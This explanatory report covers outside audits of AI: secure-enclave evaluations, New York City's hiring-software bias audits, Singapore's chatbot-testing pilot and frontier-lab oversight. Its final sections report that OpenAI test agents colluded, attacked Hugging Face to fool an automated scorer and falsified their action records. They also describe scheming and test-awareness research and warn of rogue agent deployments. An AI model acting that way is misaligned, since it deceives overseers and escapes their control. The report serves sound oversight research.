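Developers have good reasons to limit access. The most advanced commercial models already cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2025, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), and anyone who copies the weights gets the model without that expense. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can work out parts of a model's design even from its word probabilities. An assessor's notes on how to defeat the safeguards would also be valuable to an attacker. Training data may include private information, such as records that patients never agreed to share with an auditor.

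Assessors also have secrets to protect, including their test questions. If the developer sees the questions, the questions may end up in the training data, even by accident, and later models will score well without being any better.

One remedy is to let the assessor work on the model without taking a copy, either through an interface that runs the assessor's analyses on the developer's servers or in a secure room on the developer's premises. On-site inspection is routine in other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Remote interfaces are harder to secure, because some combinations of results would let an assessor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

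Confidentiality terms are a cheaper way to protect the developer's secrets. The assessor signs a non-disclosure agreement, uses an account that expires, and sees only what the task requires, while the developer logs what the assessor opens. These terms deter leaks but cannot undo them. An agreement that covers the findings as well as the trade secrets could also stop an assessor from warning anybody about a dangerous fault, so the contract should list what the assessor remains free to disclose.

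With staged disclosure, different readers get different amounts of detail. The Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* distinguishes between the developer, trusted bodies such as governments, and the public. If an assessor finds a way to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, the developer needs to see the exact prompts so it can fix the problem. The public needs to know that the safeguards failed and how serious the failure was.

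### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave can protect both sides' secrets. It is an isolated part of a computer whose memory is encrypted by the chip, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software inside, which each party can check remotely before sending its data.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with staff from the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes how it worked. The institute and Anthropic each published a mock version of their secret material, so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the original. Both then read and approved the test code. The enclave received the model and the questions through encrypted channels,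 ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, of which computation took 71 seconds. People took up most of the time, even though everyone was on the same call and very little was at stake. The model treated as secret was GPT-2, which is old and public, and the questions treated as secret were five rows from a public biology dataset. The pilot showed that two organisations could follow the procedure, but not that either would trust it with something valuable.

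*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in 2026 with unpublished prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the answers, and the evaluators could not see the weights.

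The evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. Gemini needed some of Google's private code to run, so they could not inspect everything that handled their prompts. AVERI knowingly accepted this. An enclave also depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against the user. Here the cloud provider was Google, whose services also signed and verified the proof of what the enclave was running. Most of the people who wrote the report work for Google or OpenMined, though they disclose these weaknesses themselves.

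The enclave also gave the evaluators only black-box access. They sent prompts and read answers, so a rare backdoor would have been as hard to find as in any other black-box test. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, worked with OpenMined on a similar demonstration for training data, in which outsiders could examine a private dataset without seeing its contents.

None of this helps if the developer declines to take part. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, September 2026) reported that Anthropic had not let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had previously worked together.

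### A framework for a whole engagement

Kim and colleagues published a method in January 2026 that takes an assessor from the first interview to the final report:

1. **Find the people.** The assessor names the leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected people connected with the system.
2. **Collect the evidence.** The assessor interviews them about each stage of the system's life, from the original idea to monitoring, and gathers data, code, models and documents.
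3. **Grade the system.** A table of 41 subjects, such as data collection and monitoring, sets out what "lagging", "basic", "intermediate" and "industry-leading" work looks like. The assessor grades each subject twice, once for the process and once for the outcome.
4. **Write the report.** The assessor rates each stage and the whole system on a four-point scale and recommends improvements.

The weakest grade largely decides the rating. If one subject is graded "lagging", the assessor finds that the system falls short of baseline expectations, however good the other grades are. If the assessor cannot grade a subject for lack of access, the whole system gets the lowest rating, "inadequate access", so a client cannot improve its rating by hiding the worst files. A system with only "intermediate" grades can still get the top rating, which is for meeting "state-of-the-art industry standards".

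The team tried the method on two systems and interviewed 11 people. The first system was a large company's abandoned tool for tagging business documents, and the second was a tool that a public agency was testing to help allocate housing assistance. The company's managers had pushed for the tagging tool to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". A test of the model's accuracy would not have uncovered this. In the housing project, a user who wanted to know how the model affected people had no way to find out.

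The team also presented the method to six experts, who mostly found it sound and easy to learn. One thought it too general, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Some of the people interviewed about the two systems struggled with the questions, and one doubted that people in need of housing would understand them at all.

These early trials tested the interviews more than the whole method. The researchers collected no data, performance results or documents from either system, so both would probably have received the lowest rating under the method's own rules. They interviewed no housing applicants. They applied their own method, revised it after the first system, and did not follow either organisation to see whether anything improved. They acknowledge most of these limits and call the evidence exploratory. A research centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance, funded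 part of the work.

### What a usable report contains

A reader who was not in the room should be able to work out from the report what the assessor did and how far to rely on it. The advice from the Government of Canada, Brundage and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues overlaps a good deal. Together, it asks the assessor to record:

- the purpose of the check, the claim, and the use it applies to
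- the system's boundary, version and settings
- the criteria, and why they suit the claim
- the people, documents and parts of the system the assessor had access to
- the methods, including how far people checked any automated grading
- the results, their margins of error and the known weaknesses of the test
- the conclusion, the reasons for it, and any recommendations
- the assessor's financial and other ties to the client
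- the date, and the changes that would make the findings out of date

The assessor should also list what it asked for and did not get. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether the assessor found a part of the system sound or never saw it.

Margins of error matter because small differences between systems' scores are often due to chance. The Government of Canada gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. A rival that gets 87 right has an interval of about 79% to 92%, so these results give a buyer little reason to prefer it.

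### How a narrow audit becomes a general endorsement

An accurate report can still mislead if its scope is narrow. Suppose a vendor hires an assessor to check whether version 4.1 of its sepsis model has an AUROC of at least 0.80 for adults on general wards at three hospitals. The assessor does the work well and finds 0.84. The report concludes that the model "meets the agreed criterion" and describes the scope on page six. The vendor's website calls the model "independently audited for accuracy", and a sales presentation shortens this to "independently audited".

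A fourth hospital buys version 4.3 and switches it on everywhere, including the emergency department and the children's ward. If 4,000 of the 10,000 patients the hospital monitors with it each year are adults on general wards, the audit does not apply to the other 6,000. It is weak evidence even for the 4,000, because they are at a different hospital and the model has changed twice. The audit also did not check false alarms.

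The vendor paid for a real audit, the assessor answered the question it was asked, and nobody lied. But the hospital assumed that "audited" meant somebody had looked for whatever could go wrong.

The scope can also shrink during the work. If the vendor refuses to provide the emergency department's data, the assessor can drop that department from the scope and still deliver a favourable conclusion about the wards. Kim and colleagues' lowest rating allows the assessor to report instead that it could not do the agreed work.

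The contract can prevent much of this. It can require the assessor to state the version, the patients and the main exclusions in the same sentence as the conclusion: "Version 4.1 met the AUROC criterion for adults on general wards at three hospitals; we did not examine emergency patients, children or false alarms." It can also forbid the vendor from quoting the result without the exclusions. A vendor may resist because the exclusions make the software harder to sell, but a buyer can ask for the full report and treat a refusal as a reason to run its own tests.

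## Testing a system in use: hiring software and generative applications

New York City has put into law much of what an assessor and a client would otherwise have to negotiate. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* bars employers from using certain software to screen job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it. The law took effect in July 2023, after two delays.

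Chatbots and other generative applications have no standard test of this kind. In 2025 Singapore ran a voluntary pilot to work out how to test them.

### How the bias audit works

The auditor starts with records of real applicants, including each person's sex, race or ethnicity, and result from the software. The auditor uses these records to calculate each group's *selection rate*, the share of its members whom the software moves forward. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

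Suppose 400 women and 600 men apply for jobs at a retailer, and its software selects 60 of the women and 120 of the men for interviews.

- Women's selection rate: 60 ÷ 400 = 15%
- Men's selection rate: 120 ÷ 600 = 20%
- Women's impact ratio: 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75

Women advance three-quarters as often as men. The auditor repeats the calculation for seven categories of race and ethnicity and for the 14 combinations of those categories with sex, and reports how many applicants it excluded because their category is unknown. The retailer then posts the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios on the jobs pages of its website.

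Some software gives applicants a score instead of selecting them. The auditor then uses the *scoring rate*, the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This can miss bias at the cutoff the employer uses. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio of their scoring rates is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, women get interviews a third as often as men. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that auditors also measure the gaps at other scores, in a way that reflects how employers use the software.

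### How much a ratio of 0.75 proves

Next year's applicants would give the retailer a somewhat different ratio even if the software stayed the same. A confidence interval shows how large this chance variation could be. Ratios are awkward to work with because they cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit. Statisticians usually take the natural logarithm of the ratio, whose errors are roughly symmetrical, and convert back at the end:

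1. The logarithm of 0.75 is −0.288.
2. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation, is √(1/60 − 1/400 + 1/120 − 1/600) = 0.144. The four numbers under the fractions are the women selected, all the women, the men selected and all the men.
3. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from −0.571 to −0.005.
4. Converted back, the limits are about 0.57 and 0.995.

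The interval only just excludes 1.00, the value that would mean equal rates. The audit is therefore some evidence that the software favours men, but the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

If only a tenth as many people apply, and the software selects 6 of 40 women and 12 of 60 men, the ratio is still 0.75, but the standard error rises to 0.456 and the interval runs from about 0.31 to 1.83. The audit then can't rule out that the software favours men by about three to one, or women by nearly two to one.

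The city's rules do not require auditors to calculate an interval. One of the worked examples in the rules gives ratios for groups of only four people. In another, the software selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

Auditors are allowed to leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but a percentage is a poor guide to whether a group is too small to measure. In the city's example, an auditor must include a group of four because it makes up 2.4% of the 168 applicants. In a pool of 100,000, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is easily large enough to measure.

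The choice of comparison group causes another problem. The rules compare every group with the one that the software selected most often. When there are many small groups, the top one often ranks first partly by chance, which makes the others look worse than they should. An auditor interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) pointed out that analysts have traditionally chosen the groups to compare before looking at the data.

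### The four-fifths rule and its limits

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Readers therefore tend to judge the results by the four-fifths rule, the US guideline that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The retailer's 0.75 would invite scrutiny from federal regulators, and it would have to justify its method. A ratio of 0.85 would count in the retailer's favour but would not rule out a successful lawsuit.

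The rule takes no account of how many people applied. The retailer's ratio falls below 0.8, but 100 applicants provide very little evidence of a real difference between the groups. A much larger employer that selected 17% of 40,000 women and 20% of 60,000 men would pass with a ratio of 0.85. The confidence interval would be 0.83 to 0.87, so chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap. At the men's rate, another 1,200 women would have advanced.

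The result also depends on whether one compares selection rates or rejection rates. If the software passes 90% of men and 75% of women, the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.83, which looks acceptable, but the software rejects women two and a half times as often as it rejects men.

An impact ratio also can't show whether the software finds people who can do the job. Software that chose candidates at random would have ratios close to 1.00 in a large pool but would be useless to the employer. The required audit also leaves out age, disability and anything managers do with the candidates afterwards.

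Federal support for the rule may be weakening. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that a federal memo in June argued against enforcement based on disparate impact, which means unequal outcomes whether or not anyone intended them. According to the memo, such enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main US law against discrimination at work.

### Why most employers posted nothing

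For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for audits as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Much of the sample consisted of employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so it leaned towards professional jobs.

| Employers | Checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
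|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The researchers drew the sample from a list that included employers whose audits they had already found, so the 5% who posted an audit may overstate the rate among employers in general. But the students could not see notices that employers send only to applicants, and an email survey found two more audits.

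The 373 employers with no visible audit were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided the law does not cover theirs. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", where outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the rest should have. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

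Employers can say this because the rules cover only software that "substantially assists" or replaces a human decision. Software meets that narrow definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, a retailer that gives a program's score 40% of the weight, and experience and a written test 30% each, needs an audit. Another retailer using the same program doesn't need one if it weights all three equally. Job seekers cannot see these weights or challenge what the employer says about them.

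The narrow definition was partly the result of lobbying, according to people who knew how the law was drafted. Groves and colleagues also read the 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules. Civil society groups repeatedly asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, saying employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. The city kept the test, as industry groups wanted.

Even an employer that knows the law applies has a reason not to publish its audit results. The highest fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts all year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. A published ratio of 0.7 would give the other side evidence in such a case. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

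This may help explain why the audits that Wright and colleagues found looked so favourable. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below that. Better employers may also be more willing to be audited, so the published results are a poor guide to hiring software in general.

### What the published audits contained

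Gerchick and colleagues later assembled a larger collection of 116 audits, which 31 organisations had posted by early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier study's 2.3%, which was the share of all ratios below 0.8. A full audit has 23 ratios, so if 2.3% of ratios fell below 0.8 at random, about 40% of full audits would contain at least one.

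Missing data was a larger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues estimated the possible effect by assuming that all of these applicants belonged to one group. Suppose another 100 people applied to the retailer without giving their sex. If all of them were women and the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 60 out of 500, or 12%, and the ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.60. If the software instead selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.60.

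By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Getting data could be difficult. The law binds the employer, but the software vendor often holds the records. One auditor called getting vendors to cooperate one of the biggest obstacles, and others found that confidentiality agreements blocked access. Some clients had never recorded their applicants' race or sex. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that people then guessed these from names, which the rules do not allow. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because women make up half the population.

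An auditor who has the data must still choose which records to use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the law lets an auditor leave out particular periods if the published summary discloses this. One auditor said of a client's data that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", though this auditor and others said they would never do so.

When an employer has too few records for a statistically significant audit, the rules allow "test data", which can be artificial. About 16% of the reports used such data, and at least one auditor filled in the applicants' scores with random numbers. Random scores are the same on average for every group, so the resulting ratios provide no evidence about the software.

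Employers may also rely on an audit that pools records from several companies, provided they contribute their own records or have never used the software. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in reports from different employers, mostly for tools made by HireVue, a vendor of hiring software. Someone applying to one of these employers could not tell how much of the data came from that employer, which might use a much higher cut-off score than the others and reject a different mix of people.

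Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the results.

### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises them. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but when the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32, they found at least 17 possible violations. They also called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

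In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt add that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their software. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and benefits when employers expect stricter enforcement.

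The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, so the department could not have found an employer that wrongly considered itself exempt. Job seekers are unlikely to report such an employer either, because they don't know the software exists.

The department has since become more active. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over as commissioner in early 2026. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. It also says algorithmic decisions are among the department's priorities, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports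 that Levine wants to rely on existing laws to regulate AI. For Local Law 144, the extra staff would help most if they asked employers with no published audit how they choose whom to interview.

### Singapore's pilot for generative applications

An auditor can count the outputs of hiring software because each is a yes, a no or a score. Since a chatbot produces text, someone has to decide what a good answer is before anyone can count the bad answers.

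Singapore set up the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to find out how to test generative AI applications in practice. AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the media and technology regulator IMDA, paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. More than 100 people in ten industries took part, according to the foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*. The foundation published the main report, *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, and 17 case studies on 29 May 2025.

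The firms tested whole applications rather than the models inside them. Most work on AI testing had focused on model safety, but a model that is reliable enough for a shop's chatbot may not be reliable enough for a clinic. An application also connects the model to a company's documents, data and other software, and any of these connections can fail.

For example, a tester might run such a test on a hospital chatbot that answers patients' questions after they go home. The chatbot searches the hospital's leaflets and writes a reply based on what it finds. The tester could collect 200 real questions, remove the patients' names, and ask nurses to write the correct answer to each. Some questions should have no answer in the leaflets, so the tester can check whether the chatbot refers the patient to a nurse.

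The tester should also ask each question more than once, since a generative model may answer it differently each time. If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a question one time in five, asking once has an 80% chance of missing the problem, and asking ten times reduces that chance to 11%.

Ten attempts at each of 200 questions produce 2,000 answers, which is a lot for nurses to read. The tester can use a second model as an automated grader, which compares each answer with the nurses' version and flags the wrong ones. The nurses then check a sample of its grades.

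Suppose the grader flags 160 of the 2,000 answers, or 8%. The nurses read 100 of the flagged answers, chosen at random, and agree that 65 are wrong. They also read 200 of the answers that the grader passed and find that 4 are wrong. The calculation is then as follows:

- Among the 160 flagged answers, about 65%, or 104, are really wrong.
- Among the 1,840 others, about 2%, or 37, are wrong.
- The total is about 141 wrong answers, or 7%.

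The grader's 8% was close to this, but largely because its mistakes nearly cancelled out. It flagged about 56 good answers and missed about 37 bad ones. The second number is uncertain because it is based on only 4 errors in a sample of 200, so the grader could have missed anywhere from about 14 to 93. If the missed answers include wrong doses of medicine, the hospital should have the nurses read more of the answers that the grader passed.

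The hospital also needs to know why the chatbot gives a wrong answer. The search may have found the wrong leaflet, or the model may have misinterpreted the right one. A tester can tell these failures apart by recording which leaflet the chatbot used. The hospital can then fix the search or replace the model, whichever failed.

The Singapore pilot's organisers concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board. The need for experts makes thorough testing expensive for a small company, even if a model does most of the grading.

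The pilot's 17 deployers had volunteered, so they were probably better prepared than most companies. The organisers also wanted to expand the market for outside assurance, according to *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI). The pilot is stronger evidence that outside firms can test these applications than it is of their usual reliability.

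IMDA used the lessons to draft a Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists the four risks the draft covered: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure, and vulnerability to attack. A tester might check the hospital's chatbot for data disclosure by asking it for another patient's results. The foundation planned to build the guidelines into its free testing software.

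The pilot's permanent successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025 and was still running in May 2026, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). It continues to match companies with testers and is meant to inform future testing standards. Like the pilot, it is voluntary, so a company that expects its chatbot to do badly can stay away.

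## Reviewing a frontier AI developer from outside

Hospitals and employers can test the applications they use, but many of these run on a general-purpose model from one of a few frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A hospital that tests its chatbot does not learn how well the developer protects the model from theft, or what the developer's staff do with more powerful models that the public never sees. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has audited that model too.

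At the end of 2026, outsiders test frontier models before release, investigate incidents, and have begun to work inside AI companies, but they have no agreed method. Krywko reported in September, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of this kind involves.

### Tests before release

A developer may let outsiders test a nearly finished model before release. The testers look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and for signs that the model deceives the people in charge of it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. It also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before the model's release in November 2025 (METR, 2025). Apollo Research, a safety lab, concentrates on "scheming", in which a model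 secretly works against its developer to pursue goals the developer did not intend.

Governments do similar work through the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brundage and colleagues credit both with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. CAISI now works under agreements from May 2026 and an executive order from June 2026. In Britain, a developer can still decline review, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1.

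These tests come late in a model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this matters because a developer's staff may use a model long before the public does, and some of the worst failures could happen then. For example, a model with the wrong goals could interfere with the training of its successor. A test of the model alone also does not cover the procedures that safety depends on, such as whether the company monitors every place where the model runs. Models may also recognise that they are being tested.

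Apollo wants to become an evaluator that works inside companies, so it benefits if companies accept this argument. But Apollo has a good example in an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, which happened while OpenAI was still testing its agents internally.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI was measuring how well AI agents could exploit flaws in software when hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. OpenAI invited METR to find out what the agents had done and why. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, was published on 26 August 2026.

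Three researchers, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, though they had planned a single two-day visit. After their first report, they returned to ask how OpenAI had put the data together and to run more experiments. In their second report, they pointed out that the data was incomplete, so OpenAI invited them back again and gave them more. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

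OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Some also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Investigators who rely on such transcripts have to consider that the agents may have altered them.

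METR's evidence about the agents was unusually direct, but the investigation covered little else. OpenAI set the dates it covered, and almost all the transcripts came from the week of 7–13 July. The investigation excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The report therefore describes how the agents cooperated but does not establish whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

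The amount of material was another difficulty. The three researchers had six days for 1,300 extremely long transcripts, which would have meant reading about 70 each per day. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. A small fraction of the relevant activity was also missing from the data.

OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's public report, except for the scope and terms of the work, which METR could always describe. METR's private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the public report notes otherwise.

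METR also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. METR acknowledges that some of its judgement calls were affected by knowing that a report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions. It took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments and valued that use at about $400,000.

### Why audit the company as well as the product

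METR looked at one incident, while Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company and to keep doing so as it changes. In what they call "frontier AI auditing", outsiders with secure access to confidential information verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The proposal covers companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best and do not have public weights.

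The main reason to audit the company is that it can cause harm without releasing anything. Suppose a developer's public chatbot passes every test, but the weights of a stronger, unreleased model sit on a poorly protected server. A thief who copies them gets the stronger model without any of the safeguards around the chatbot. To notice this, an auditor would have to examine the company's computers and its rules on who can use them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover digital systems, computing hardware and governance, and four kinds of risk:

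- misuse, such as a criminal who uses a model for a cyberattack
- unintended behaviour, such as a model that pursues the wrong goal
- poor information security, which could let someone steal a model or users' data
- effects that emerge in society, such as addiction to AI

An outside auditor can read a company's confidential material and publish a conclusion. Requiring the company to publish more of that material would not be enough, because some details would help attackers and others take an expert to interpret. Outside review is also useful because the company's own safety staff may be under pressure to approve a model before a launch date, or may have come to share their colleagues' assumptions. An auditor who works with several developers can also compare them and pass on good practices, which no single company's safety team can do.

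The benefits of audits depend on how many companies take part. If only careful developers agree to them, those developers pay the costs while careless ones keep making similar claims at less expense. Brundage and colleagues hope that customers, investors and insurers will reward audited companies, which would give the others a reason to join.

Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that would carry out these audits, including METR and Apollo, or for AIUC, which insures and certifies AI agents. They know the work well, but they also stand to gain from more of it. The paper notes that not every author endorses every claim.

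### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits of the same developer can deserve very different amounts of trust, because one auditor may accept the company's account of its systems while another checks each part of it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference.

| Level | What it requires | What it supports | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
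| AAL-1 | Auditors examine a particular system and rely heavily on information from the company | Conclusions about that system, provided the company's information is right | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and take a broader view of its risks | Conclusions about the company as well as the system | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
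| AAL-3 | Auditors take still less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | More confidence, including that the auditors have not missed subtle errors | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors verify enough for themselves to rule out significant deception by the company | Conclusions that hold even if the company wants to mislead the auditors | Not yet feasible |

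Suppose a developer claims to monitor every AI agent that its staff use. An AAL-1 auditor might test the monitoring on one system and accept the company's list of the others. An AAL-2 auditor might interview engineers and compare the list with internal records. An AAL-3 auditor might go through all the relevant systems and look for agents that everyone had overlooked. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to find agents that managers had hidden. That would probably require a way to account for the company's computers without relying on its records.

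Most of the difficulty is in that last step. A company that wants to hide something can leave it out of the records it supplies, and an auditor who sees only those records may find them consistent. Higher levels also take more time and money, so they make sense mainly where a mistake could be very serious. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to start with small pilots of AAL-3 and later AAL-4 while researchers work on the missing technology.

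Two pilots have since tried parts of this. AVERI's test of a Google model in a secure enclave protected both sides' secrets but gave the auditors only black-box access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) looked more broadly at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR confidential information and access to their most capable internal models, including the models' chains of thought. METR studied the models' capabilities and apparent goals, and how well the companies monitored them.

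According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge. Within a few months, OpenAI's agents were coordinating in secret, which makes the warning look well founded. But the companies took part voluntarily and supplied the information themselves, so the pilot could not meet AAL-4, which would require ruling out deception.

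### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed that outside "embedded evaluators" work inside frontier companies all the time, with the same kind of access as employees. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called on developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Embedded evaluators are meant to let others check that a company has slowed down, because a test of a finished model provides little evidence of how fast the company is training the next one.

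The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments and would report incidents. They would also help assess finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compares the idea to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei asked governments to require those rivals to do the same.

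In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for a law on frontier AI. The others were risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and slower development. By then the White House and AI companies had agreed on an accord that called for similar steps.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company started to give a METR team this access in October and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with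 them as they would with colleagues.

#### The risk of capture

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that Amodei's view of the task was "extremely naive". Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people. He argues that an auditor with a million documents and nobody to explain them gets no more done than one with no documents.

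Embedded evaluators would have people to ask, but Chiodo worries that once they have a badge and a desk and enjoy the Friday drinks, they will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

A company cannot fully address both of Chiodo's concerns, because evaluators who talk to engineers every day will get to know them. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before anyone moves between auditing a company and working in the industry. This would make evaluators less likely to go easy on a possible future employer, but it would not stop them from becoming friends with the staff. Having a second team elsewhere review the evaluators' conclusions might help more.

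#### The right to redact

Amodei wants evaluators to be free to publish, but Anthropic would keep the right to redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei's essay partly addresses this objection by ruling out redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable. Edwards nevertheless expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

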